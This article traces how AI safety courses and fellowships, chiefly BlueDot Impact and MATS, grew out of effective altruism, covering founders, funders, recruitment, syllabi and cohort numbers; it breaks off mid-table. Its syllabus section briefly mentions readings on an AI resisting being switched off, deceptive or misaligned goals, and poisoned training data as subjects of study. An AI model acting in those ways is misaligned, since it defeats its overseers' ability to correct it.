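# Effective altruist origins of AI safety training and fellowship programs

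## What the training programs are and what an effective altruist origin means

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People often enter it through short training programs that are not part of a degree. Nonprofits run many of these programs, and student groups, AI companies and governments run others. A course is part-time, usually online, and taught in small discussion groups. A bootcamp is a few weeks of full-time technical training. A fellowship offers weeks or months of supervised research or policy work, usually with a stipend. A cohort is the group of people who enter a program in the same round.

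Running such programs is a form of field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them rather than doing the field's research. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring needs and training routes, Żurek (2026) also counts career advice, matching candidates with employers and advising donors as field-building. Funders sometimes call this work capacity building.

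Several of the best-known programs began in student groups or research initiatives close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It is less clear whether the people who have joined since 2023 still come from EA or from machine learning jobs and university departments unconnected to it.

### Effective altruism, AI risk and FTX

The movement's introductory web page, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes effective altruism as both a philosophy and a global network. The philosophy is that people should use evidence and reason to decide where their time and money will help most, and that a stranger's welfare counts as much as a neighbor's. The name dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and the careers service 80,000 Hours formed a joint parent body and voted to call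 it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Concern about AI risk came into effective altruism from neighboring groups. In the late 2000s, people interested in effective charity began to mix with people worried about future technology, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute in California. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety as a school of thought to these two. They worried about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and argued that an AI system far more capable than people could pose one.

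AI safety's link to effective altruism rests partly on a calculation of expected lives saved. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, also count everyone who might live later, which makes the figure enormous. Few people were working on AI risk at the time, which made it more attractive to a movement that looks for neglected problems. When members rated causes in 2015, they put global health and poverty clearly first. By 2024 they rated AI risk just as highly, and about a third of those surveyed gave it top priority.

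In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as foundational to AI safety. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold this community together. Their claim is about the field as a whole and doesn't establish how any one program finds its participants.

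The movement briefly had a second very large source of money. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that opened in February 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By September 1 it had awarded $160 million. Groups that promote effective altruism received a substantial part, and some of the money reached AI safety training.

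FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned on November 10 in an open letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that they expected the fund to be unable to honor many of the grants it had already committed. One of the five signatories was William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism, so the scandal affected the movement's reputation as well as its funding. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

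The movement has not fully recovered from either kind of damage. In August 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described it as still recovering from FTX, although share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies could bring it far more than it lost. The name has also become a political target. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

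### From reading group to job

Ruth, an invented entrant to AI safety, is finishing a computer science degree in Leeds. A friend brings her to a weekly reading group on AI risk. She likes it and signs up for a BlueDot Impact online course that takes a few hours a week. The next year she gets a place at ARENA, a bootcamp in London, and spends several weeks there writing machine learning code alongside other trainees.

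Ruth then applies to MATS, a fellowship that places each fellow with an established researcher, and MATS rejects her. She does a part-time remote project through another program, SPAR, writes up the results, and gets into MATS on her second application. At the end of the fellowship she has a draft paper and a supervisor who will vouch for her, and a nonprofit research group hires her.

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical student of their own, whose path they say approximates a real one. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The student does this without attending a bootcamp or fellowship, so Ruth's sequence is common but not required.

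Data on how people move between programs are thin. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, assembled a dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni and counted those who had gone directly from one program to another. Thirteen had moved between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, and seven between MATS and ARENA. GovAI, whose fellowships cover AI governance, had equally strong links with three other policy programs. These counts include moves in either direction and are small next to 600 alumni. They show that some people do more than one program, but not that most take the steps in Ruth's order.

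The last step, from fellowship to job, is also less certain than the sequence implies. Clay's figures suggest that around 80% of alumni go on to work in the field, but Żurek is cautious about that number and expects lower rates for short or remote programs. Senior researchers who could supervise newcomers are scarce, so employers look for juniors who can already work alone. People who want to manage programs or run an organization have a harder time, because most fellowships select for research skill. Żurek thinks personal connections are their most likely way into the field.

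Żurek came from effective altruism, having organized an EA community before joining the field-building track of the Astra Fellowship, a six-month stay in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Scale in 2026

Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programs in 2026. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many still leave places unfilled. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort alone, roughly as many people as all the research programs together were expected to graduate that year. Żurek also identified 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year.

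The 2,000 to 2,500 figure is a forecast. Żurek gathered the material in late April, gives no breakdown by program, and had been in AI safety for only four months at publication. People who run the programs were already using the same range, so it is hard to treat as an independent estimate. Someone like Ruth could also be counted twice if she finished two programs in the same year. Żurek warns that the review relies heavily on a few organizations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

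There is a bigger gap in the data on the size of the field. The latest good estimate Żurek could find of how many people work full-time on AI safety dates from 2023. Without a newer one, nobody can say what share of the field's newcomers come through the programs. The forecast is good enough to give the order of magnitude, which is thousands of fellows a year, not counting online courses.

### Four meanings of an effective altruist origin

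A claim that a program comes out of effective altruism can be about its founders, its funders, where it recruits or what its participants believe, and it can be true of some of these but not others.

Suppose two former organizers of a student EA group start a bootcamp in 2022, with most of the budget coming from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By 2026 both founders have left. Most applicants now hear of the bootcamp from a lecturer or a LinkedIn post, and in an anonymous survey four of the 30 participants call themselves effective altruists. A critic who calls the bootcamp an EA project is right about its founders and funding, but a participant would also be right to say that hardly anyone there is an effective altruist.

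Two people who mean different things by "effective altruist origin" could agree on every fact and still argue about whether a program has one, so it helps to have a separate test for each meaning.

A program passes the founder test if its founders belonged to the effective altruism (EA) movement when they started it, or if they started it inside an EA organization. Good evidence includes launch announcements, early staff pages, the founders' own accounts and records of which body hosted the program in its first year. Attending one EA conference is not enough to show that a founder belonged to the movement. The result stays the same even if other people take over the program, so it is weak evidence about someone who enrolls four years later.

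The funder test measures the share of a program's budget that comes from donors with roots in effective altruism. Grant databases and charity accounts can show this share if they give amounts and years, but a logo on a website can't. Coefficient Giving counts as such a donor because it grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, one of the groups from which the movement formed. But Żurek thinks it probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If so, most nonprofit programs will pass the test, and it will do little to distinguish them. A grant also shows only that a grantmaker approved of the program, and the fellows may never have heard of that grantmaker.

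**Recruitment.** The best evidence is the referral source, meaning the person, website or organization through which an applicant says they heard of the program. Some programs publish these figures. To be useful for the period since 2023, they should be broken down by cohort, with separate numbers for applicants and for those admitted, because selection can change the mix. A referral source still usually captures only the last step in how someone reached the program. Ruth would probably write "ARENA" on her MATS form, although a friend's reading group first interested her in the subject, and a reader of the form could not tell whether that group had any tie to effective altruism. Also asking applicants where they first came across AI safety would fix much of this problem.

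Only participants can provide evidence of their beliefs, ideally through anonymous surveys at the start and end of the program, with published response rates. The second survey matters because a program might turn participants into effective altruists.

People's fear of an AI catastrophe is a poor indicator of whether they are effective altruists, so it is better to ask them directly. Forlini cites critics who see the attacks on effective altruism as a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk, and many of the people who are concerned have no connection to the movement. Many effective altruists also put global health or animal welfare first.

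After FTX's collapse and the attacks from Washington, some people may hold most of the movement's views but reject the effective altruist label, so counting only people who use it could give too low a number. A better survey would ask separately about the label and the views behind it. For example, it could ask whether distant strangers and future people count equally, and whether the respondent chose AI safety after comparing it with other causes.

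## BlueDot Impact: from Cambridge reading groups to large online courses

BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit whose online course Ruth took, teaches AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity for free. BlueDot calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field" on the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course. That claim is hard to check without recent data on the field's size. The courses started in an effective altruism group.

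### The EA Cambridge course

In 2020, the only regular event in Cambridge, England, for people curious about AI safety was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and stopped coming, and experienced members had to keep explaining the same basics. That November, Dewi Erwan, an organizer at EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, talked about the problem with Richard Ngo, a PhD student at the university. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum.

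They tried it out between January and March 2021 on ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, each took five of them through seven weeks of readings. Erwan had been preparing a larger course in Cambridge, but because of the pandemic he took applications online. He expected about 50 and got more than 250. EA Cambridge ran the course that summer with 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them outside Britain.

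The format also came from effective altruism. EA student groups already ran an introductory reading seminar, the "EA Fellowship", and EA Cambridge could build its course quickly by giving the seminar new readings. The organizers of RAISE, an earlier attempt at an online AI safety course, had tried to write their own teaching material and failed, and one of them later thought this explained why the two projects turned out differently. EA Cambridge advertised on AI safety mailing lists and on the mailing list and Slack workspace for EA groups, so many of the first applicants were probably already in or near the movement.

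Some people in the field thought the course was a bad idea. Some of these critics had taught themselves from blog posts and papers, and expected any serious researcher to do the same. Others feared that the course would draw attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and inspire someone to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organizers replied that even very able people were losing months or years trying to learn the field alone. The worry about publicity faded after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AGI was regularly in the news.

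### The founders

Erwan needed someone to run the AI safety course, and Jamie Bernardi took it on in 2021. Bernardi tells the story in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his old college's magazine. He had studied physics at Cambridge and spent two years writing sound-recognition software at a start-up. During the pandemic he also worked part-time with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute on a learning algorithm that asks a person for help when an action might cause harm. He left his job on a grant to continue that research, but demand for the course grew so fast that he ended up working on the course instead.

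Bernardi, Erwan and Will Saunter, who had been at the same college as Bernardi, founded BlueDot in August 2022. Their seed grant came from a philanthropic foundation that Bernardi doesn't name.

Erwan had the closest ties to effective altruism. The notes to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) introduce him as a former executive director of EA Cambridge. At the time of the interview he was also biosecurity adviser to the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, which ran its own fellowship. BlueDot easily passes the founder test because one founder had led an EA group, and that group had hosted the courses. Bernardi's attachment to the movement is harder to judge, since someone could work with the Future of Humanity Institute without being an effective altruist.

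### What BlueDot has written about its origins

Later in 2022, BlueDot Impact announced its launch on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The founders wrote that they wanted more people working on the world's most pressing problems and pursuing "high-impact careers", language familiar to Forum readers. They introduced themselves as the team that had run the AGI Safety Fundamentals and Alternative Protein Fundamentals courses, without naming effective altruism or EA Cambridge. The commenters didn't ask about the movement either. They complained that another organization called BlueDot already worked in biosecurity.

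BlueDot Impact's current account, under "Our story" in *About us*, is shorter. It begins with reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and again doesn't mention effective altruism. In job advertisements from early 2026, BlueDot Impact gave a longer version, about a few people in Cambridge who hoped to enter the field and saw no obvious first step.

BlueDot's launch announcement already left out the name "effective altruism", so FTX doesn't seem to be the reason for the omission. Effective altruists reading the announcement on their own forum didn't need to be told of the connection, but someone who finds the website through an advertisement would probably take "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" to mean a university activity. BlueDot gives no reason for the wording. It remains in contact with the movement, and in 2026 it used the EA Forum to publish its rules for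 local groups that want to run their own versions of its courses.

### A week on the course

For the round that began in January 2022, Ngo's curriculum had an optional introduction to machine learning, seven weeks of readings and a final project. Each week participants read a few articles and chose one of two exercises. They then met online for 90 minutes in groups of four to six, with a facilitator who had discussion prompts. EA Cambridge grouped people by how much they already knew about machine learning and AI safety. Facilitators earned $1,000 for the eight weeks.

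After the last readings, participants had several weeks to work on a project of their choice, which they presented at a closing session. In the summer 2021 round, projects took about ten hours, and many participants wanted more time or more expert help.

About 120 of the 168 people on that summer course came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. Half of the 168 returned a feedback form. Of those, 42% had become more worried about AI, 5% had become less worried, and most of the rest hadn't changed their minds. People who enjoyed the course were probably more likely to return the form.

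Ngo maintained the alignment curriculum himself through 2022. Pour (2023), a podcast host who had taken the course, also credits David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, with helping create BlueDot's courses.

BlueDot Impact still teaches in small groups, but at a different pace. Most people now start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course that they can take over five weeks or five days. Each of its five sessions consists of three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call with about eight other participants.

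Adam Jones, then on BlueDot's staff, reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) that 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round. BlueDot Impact now runs projects as a separate course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, instead of including them in the basic course. It gives priority to people who have finished Technical AI Safety.

### What changed in the syllabus

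The table sets Ngo's syllabus for early 2022 beside the 2026 outlines of Technical AI Safety and AGI Strategy.

| Subject | Early 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How AI could cause catastrophe | Misaligned goals, power-seeking, deception | Loss of control, authoritarianism, biological misuse |
| Training AI to behave well | Learning from human demonstrations and feedback | Human feedback, filtered training data, other safety techniques |
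| Supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check | A full week on amplification, debate and related methods | One of several techniques |
| Looking inside the model | Half a week | A full unit |
| Testing models and limiting damage | No week of its own | Two units |
| Governance | One week, or a separate track | A separate course |

Ngo asked participants to spend much of their time on arguments about systems that didn't exist yet. They read a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and resist being switched off. They also read Hubinger and colleagues on inner alignment, the problem that a system can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Several other writers on the reading list worked at Open Philanthropy or at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.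 Ngo also assigned ordinary machine learning material, including a lecture by Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, and an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

In 2026 participants spend more of their time studying what AI companies already do. In the outline of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course, one lesson covers how companies test for safety, with separate options for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The last technical unit is about limiting harm, assuming that some will get past the other safeguards.

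The current course still covers human feedback, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the danger of losing control of AI. It leaves out MIRI's attempt to describe intelligent agents mathematically, which was in the sixth week of Ngo's course. BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course, which came between the two, also left this out and already had units on human feedback, control and interpretability.

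BlueDot's 2026 outlines list lesson titles without authors' names, so it is easier to tell which ideas lasted than which writers did. According to one participant's summary, the 2025 course, also titled *Technical AI Safety*, covered Anthropic's research on poisoned training data and its policy for deciding when a model is too risky to release, as well as the methods of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. These topics are very different from Bostrom's work, but one summary isn't enough to establish that the readings no longer include him.

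AGI Strategy, which BlueDot keeps rewriting, is closer in subject to the first half of Ngo's course. In early 2026, BlueDot let participants choose among threats that included pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure and "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence over society. The course then covered three layers of defense: preventing dangerous training, constraining what AI can do, and withstanding the harm it causes. By September, BlueDot had replaced the three layers with a unit on strategies for the transition to AGI, including a lesson on objections to those strategies.

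MAIA, an AI safety student group at MIT, still uses the older framework. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* curriculum (2026) has separate units on outer alignment (rewarding the right goal) and inner alignment.

### How many people have taken the courses

According to BlueDot's timeline, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The courses became monthly in 2025. The timeline's 2026 entry lists a total of more than 10,000, and by December the figure on the AGI Strategy page was 12,000.

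The 2022 figure of 400 doesn't quite match BlueDot Impact's other records. In a later study of that year's alignment course, BlueDot reported 450 applications and 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. The 400 may also include people on the governance track. The timeline leaves out EA Cambridge's 168 participants from the summer before, since it lists the 2022 course as the first and BlueDot called it the second.

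It is also unclear whether 900 and 3,500 are yearly figures or running totals. If they are yearly, BlueDot had trained 4,800 people by the end of 2024. But BlueDot still gave its total as "over 5,000" after raising $35 million, a sum it can't have reached before 2025. Yearly figures would therefore mean that its monthly courses added very few people at first, which is hard to believe. The figures are more likely running totals, in which case about 2,500 people probably took a course in 2024.

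Growth in these totals also overstates growth in teaching. People counted in the 2021 figure had signed up for seven weeks of discussion and an optional final project, while a person counted in the 2026 figure may have spent five days on a course.

### Grants, in-person programs and San Francisco

BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026. It has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. When it had five staff, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and set a goal of 100,000 by 2030.

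Courses alone may not be enough to reach that goal, because a graduate still needs a job and perhaps an income while looking for one. On its home page in November 2026, BlueDot Impact offered Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving their jobs for the field. It also offered grants of the same size to journalists and to people starting new projects, and Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for smaller projects and events.

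BlueDot's grants have grown quickly. According to the title of a 2026 blog post listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), BlueDot had given out $50,000 in rapid grants and wanted to triple that. Its grants of all kinds now total $12.6 million, so nearly all the money has probably gone into the larger awards.

BlueDot also runs in-person programs, such as Incubator Week, for people who have already decided to work on AI safety. It has tested a "startup studio" that helps people found new organizations and first worked on stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. Staff look for promising participants during the courses and introduce them to employers and fellowship organizers. BlueDot says its alumni have entered MATS, ARENA, SPAR and five other programs. MATS's *Dewi Erwan* lists Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, as a mentor.

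### Referrals and paid advertising

In early 2024 most BlueDot participants still applied on someone's recommendation, including 60% of those accepted to the course Jones reviewed in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. The EA community accounted for 20% of everyone accepted and 80,000 Hours for another 15%. At least a third of the course therefore came through effective altruism, and possibly more, since Jones couldn't identify the source of the recommendation for a further 20%.

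BlueDot also accepted these applicants at higher rates, taking 58% of those from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and reasoning. Jones thought they were more likely to share BlueDot's view of AI safety and to have worked out how they might contribute. The assessors didn't score where an applicant had heard of the course, but they looked for a clear path to impact, which could still favor people who had learned to think about careers the way 80,000 Hours does.

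BlueDot also paid for advertisements on LinkedIn in the same round. It accepted 14% of the applicants they brought in, the lowest rate for any source. A third of those it accepted dropped out, and none produced a high-quality project, though the numbers were small.

For its next alignment course, in June, BlueDot Impact advertised on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit, Blind (a forum for tech employees) and DEV (a site for programmers). It aimed mainly at software engineers and machine learning professionals, and results improved a good deal. Applicants from LinkedIn were now slightly stronger than those from other sources. Although the program had grown out of a student-friendly EA group, BlueDot chose not to advertise to university students. They were cheaper to reach, but undergraduates on the March course had attended 5.9 sessions on average, compared with 7.6 for professionals, and BlueDot thought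 students were less likely to end up working in the field.

BlueDot Impact said it used paid marketing to reach people outside its existing network. Its August 2024 governance course received more than 1,100 applications, and advertising brought in about 15% of the people it accepted. BlueDot blamed the poor performance of its Politico ads on cluttered designs with text too small to read.

Even these figures are approximate, because many applicants write only "LinkedIn" when asked on the application form how they heard of a course. That could mean an advertisement, a friend's post or a message. BlueDot Impact traced at least 32% of such answers to its paid advertising.

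BlueDot kept recruiting through its old network. In early 2025, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Ambassador* advertised a paid role for people already active in AI safety communities who could write to potential applicants. BlueDot was apparently still buying advertisements in December 2026, since visitors to its website could accept cookies that measure advertisements and link visits to applications. The detailed figures on where participants came from all date from 2024, and most of BlueDot's alumni enrolled after that.

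### The claim about jobs

BlueDot says on its home page that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." It doesn't define an impactful role there or explain which courses and years the figure covers, how it traced graduates, or whether it counts those who already had such a role when they enrolled.

The 25% figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other claims. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, but BlueDot says on its course pages that hundreds of alumni now work to make AI go well. Many of the 10,000 may never have finished a course. The 25% might cover only recent graduates, or only those who answered a survey, and an "impactful role" might include a short fellowship or a job in biosecurity.

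The best available evidence of whether the courses changed careers is BlueDot's study of its 2022 alignment course, which compared what participants were doing when they applied with what they were doing two years later. By then 123 of them, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they applied. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 123, about 6% of all participants, would have been doing something else without the course. It believed it had helped another 85 find good work sooner or do it better.

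The estimate of 20 is rough because it depends on people's plans in 2022 and their survey answers in 2024, but it still shows how much the two measures can differ. If the course attracts people who were already heading for the field, a large share of them will get jobs there whatever BlueDot teaches. The 25% on the home page doesn't separate those people from the ones whose careers the course changed.

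## MATS: from a Stanford initiative to a large research fellowship

MATS began as a next step for people who had finished the EA Cambridge course. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) asked the course's discussion leaders to name the most promising participants, interviewed those participants, and took some on for a paid six-week trial. SERI called the program ML Alignment Theory Scholars. The only mentor was Evan Hubinger, who earlier that year had taught half of the Cambridge course's first ten students.

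Scholars spent ten hours a week on the trial. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each then picked a piece of earlier research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing about AI alignment. Their final task was to write a "distillation" of it, explaining the idea more clearly and taking it a little further. In its announcement that December, SERI MATS promised 10 to 15 distillations within two weeks and invited readers to vote and comment on them. Hubinger would then decide who went on to two months of original research on a problem from his list.

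The organizers wanted to help people move from a reading group to a job in the field. When a reader asked what "alignment theory" meant, one organizer said it meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. MATS has since become very different from that description.

### SERI and Stanford's effective altruists

SERI was about 18 months old at the time of the trial. Its leaders were the Stanford academics Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who had studied climate change and the role of computers in nuclear war. Since 2019 they had taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", which covered nuclear war, climate change, plague and uncontrollable AI.

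The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described SERI as an alliance between several parts of the university and the local effective altruism community. Luby told the newspaper that Open Philanthropy and someone from effective altruism had contacted him about the course, and that they had discussed how to help students who took these risks seriously. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism, helped design SERI's first summer program, which offered undergraduates $7,500 for a project planned with a mentor. Climate change was the most popular subject among applicants.

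By 2021 SERI also had a reading group on AI safety and a summer research program with the Future of Humanity Institute. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, which recommended SERI to donors partly because it could become a "talent pipeline". Founders Pledge relied on research by Open Philanthropy, which was already funding SERI, so the recommendation was not very independent.

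SERI was therefore a faculty initiative that effective altruists had helped to set up. MATS seems to have come mostly from the effective altruists rather than the faculty. Its first scholars came from an EA group's course, and no Stanford professors mentored them. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* page now lists SERI's concerns as ranging from nuclear war to extreme climate change, and does not include AI.

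### Leaving Stanford

For summer 2022, SERI took open applications and had at least six mentors. The next winter it ran MATS jointly with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that had helped with the finances since the trial.

Nobody seems to have announced when MATS left SERI, but grant records narrow down the date. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy still described MATS as SERI's program. In November it described a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support, which paid the scholars' stipends, and didn't mention SERI. A few weeks later, *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (Rocket, 2023) introduced the program as "MATS, formerly SERI MATS".

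MATS lists Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith as its co-founders, and both still lead it. Kidd, now chief executive, organized the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021 and finished a physics PhD there in 2022. He did alignment research for SERI and became co-director of MATS in 2022, after the trial. Smith, the chief operating officer, studied particle physics and teaching at Stanford, did research at CERN and organized educational programs. His biography on the MATS website doesn't mention effective altruism. MATS passes the founder test because of Kidd's work organizing the Queensland group, but less clearly than BlueDot does.

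The current staff come from a wider range of backgrounds. The head of the program team used to organize effective altruism and AI safety groups in Boston, and the person who recruits and selects fellows previously built hiring systems for EA and AI safety organizations. Many of the research managers had other careers first, including one who analyzed data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and another who was an American diplomat for ten years. Several staff entered AI safety through BlueDot's courses, and the chair of BlueDot's board also sits on the board of MATS.

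### Why mentors choose the fellows

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes the program's fifth cohort in unusual detail. MATS chose the mentors first. Its executive team asked how much each researcher's work was likely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of the work, and what the researcher would do without MATS. A researcher who already had plenty of assistants through a university was a weaker candidate, because MATS would add less. An effective altruist grantmaker would ask much the same questions.

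The mentors then chose the scholars, as MATS called its fellows at the time. MATS thought researchers were the best judges of who could contribute to their own projects. It also started with the mentors because the number of scholars it could afford depended partly on how much funders liked the list of mentors.

Most MATS mentors set applicants difficult questions or tasks. Of 429 applicants, 63 (15%) got places, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. One mentor could easily have rejected an applicant whom another would have accepted. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, put 30 people through a month of remote training and kept ten, mainly based on a short research project done in pairs.

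MATS also paid a testing company, CodeSignal, to check some applicants' programming. Among accepted scholars who took the test, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS planned to use the test more widely. In a 2026 analysis of several later cohorts, however, it found that CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors rated them afterward. This weak relation is partly to be expected if most of those admitted had done well on the test. Even the best combination of facts from the application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

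Choosing mentors became harder as more people applied. For the Winter 2024-25 program, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to take 80. It recruited 12 advisers from AI safety nonprofits, company safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers to score the mentor applicants. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least seven out of ten, and added some who scored between five and seven to get a wider range of research.

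MATS picks advisers, who help pick mentors, who pick fellows. It calls this arrangement a "chain of trust". One reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge a chain that started with anonymous advisers, and MATS later published some of their names. All the advisers had worked on existential risk from AI. A newcomer from an ordinary machine learning job could still become a fellow, but only by impressing a mentor whom people already in the field had approved.

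### Ten weeks in Berkeley

The main part of the Winter 2023-24 program ran from January 8 to March 15. Most scholars worked at Lighthaven, a converted inn in Berkeley that also provided housing, and five took part entirely from home. Scholars met their mentors at least once a week, and the median scholar got two hours of a mentor's time per week, including written messages.

Halfway through the program, every scholar had to submit a research plan explaining how AI could cause serious harm, how the research might help prevent it, and what steps the project would involve. Ten former scholars graded the plans. Some scholars reused their plans as grant applications, since both had to explain why the work would reduce risk. At the end of the program, each scholar gave a ten-minute talk to the cohort and local researchers.

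MATS introduced research managers that winter. Earlier cohorts could book optional sessions with support staff, mostly about productivity and career plans. In autumn 2023, MATS ran a trial with the scholars of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of them every week, asked about progress and obstacles, and sent Perez a short report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of his own individual meetings, so MATS offered the service to everyone. The benefit to a typical scholar was smaller, with a median estimate of 10% more work done.

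Scholars received $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, down from $40 an hour the previous summer. The cut let MATS take about 18 more scholars. MATS had asked former scholars what they would have accepted, and the average answer was $13.50. About a third said they would have come without a stipend. The respondents had already accepted a place and enjoyed it, so the survey couldn't show how many other people a lower stipend would deter.

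Fifty scholars applied to continue into an extension phase from April to July, and MATS accepted 36. It considered the mentor's opinion, the grade on the research plan, and whether the scholar had won outside funding, typically from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism. Grantmakers close to the movement thus had some influence over who stayed, although mentors had made the original choice. Just over half of the accepted scholars worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that Kidd and Smith had co-founded.

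Many of the 63 were already moving toward careers in the field. When MATS asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 37% said alignment research, with or without a mentor, and 21% said work unrelated to alignment at a technology company. Nearly half were students, and 28% had a PhD or were working toward one.

### From theory to experiments

For the first few cohorts, MATS depended on the Cambridge course to teach people the basics. In its 2022 call for applicants on the EA Forum, SERI wanted people who understood the field as well as someone who had completed "EA Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals course". Accepted applicants spent four weeks on online readings and discussions before starting research. In 2022 SERI also asked for technical research experience, and by April 2023 SERI MATS wanted this experience to be generally at postgraduate level. It encouraged people who didn't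 meet every requirement to apply anyway.

Scholars who joined in summer 2023 took Alignment 201, the sequel to the Cambridge course, before going to Berkeley. The next winter, MATS replaced it with seven weekly discussions on questions such as how AGI will arise, how hard alignment is, what AI companies are doing, and which government measures would reduce the risk. The course's designers had written it for part-time online students with varied backgrounds and plans, and MATS thought it could do better for full-time researchers who were all in one place.

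The median scholar attended four of the seven discussions, and more than half of the scholars would have preferred fewer. MATS decided to make the discussions optional for later cohorts. Scholars could then complete the program without studying the general arguments about AI risk as a group, though each still had to make such an argument for one project in the research plan.

The research had also changed. MATS called Winter 2023-24 the cohort most dominated by empirical research, meaning experiments on actual AI systems. About half of the final presentations were on interpretability, which MATS thought was too many. A year later, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, and more of those who tested models for dangerous abilities or worked on controlling them.

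Kidd has compared MATS to an index fund because it supports many approaches without betting heavily on one. He made the comparison in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. MATS sponsors the podcast, and its host has donated to MATS. MATS sorts researchers into "connectors", who come up with new research programs, "iterators", who develop existing ones through experiments, and "amplifiers", who help teams grow. Employers have mostly wanted iterators, according to the host's summary, though this is starting to change as AI takes over more of the programming. The 2021 trial's essays on other people's theories would have been an odd way to look for iterators.

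In 2026 fellows could still do theoretical work. They could study the mathematics of trustworthy agents or join the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave.

### The 2026 cohorts

The Summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far. MATS advertised places for 120 fellows on its *Summer 2026* page. The table compares this cohort with Winter 2023-24.

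| | Winter 2023-24 | Summer 2026 |
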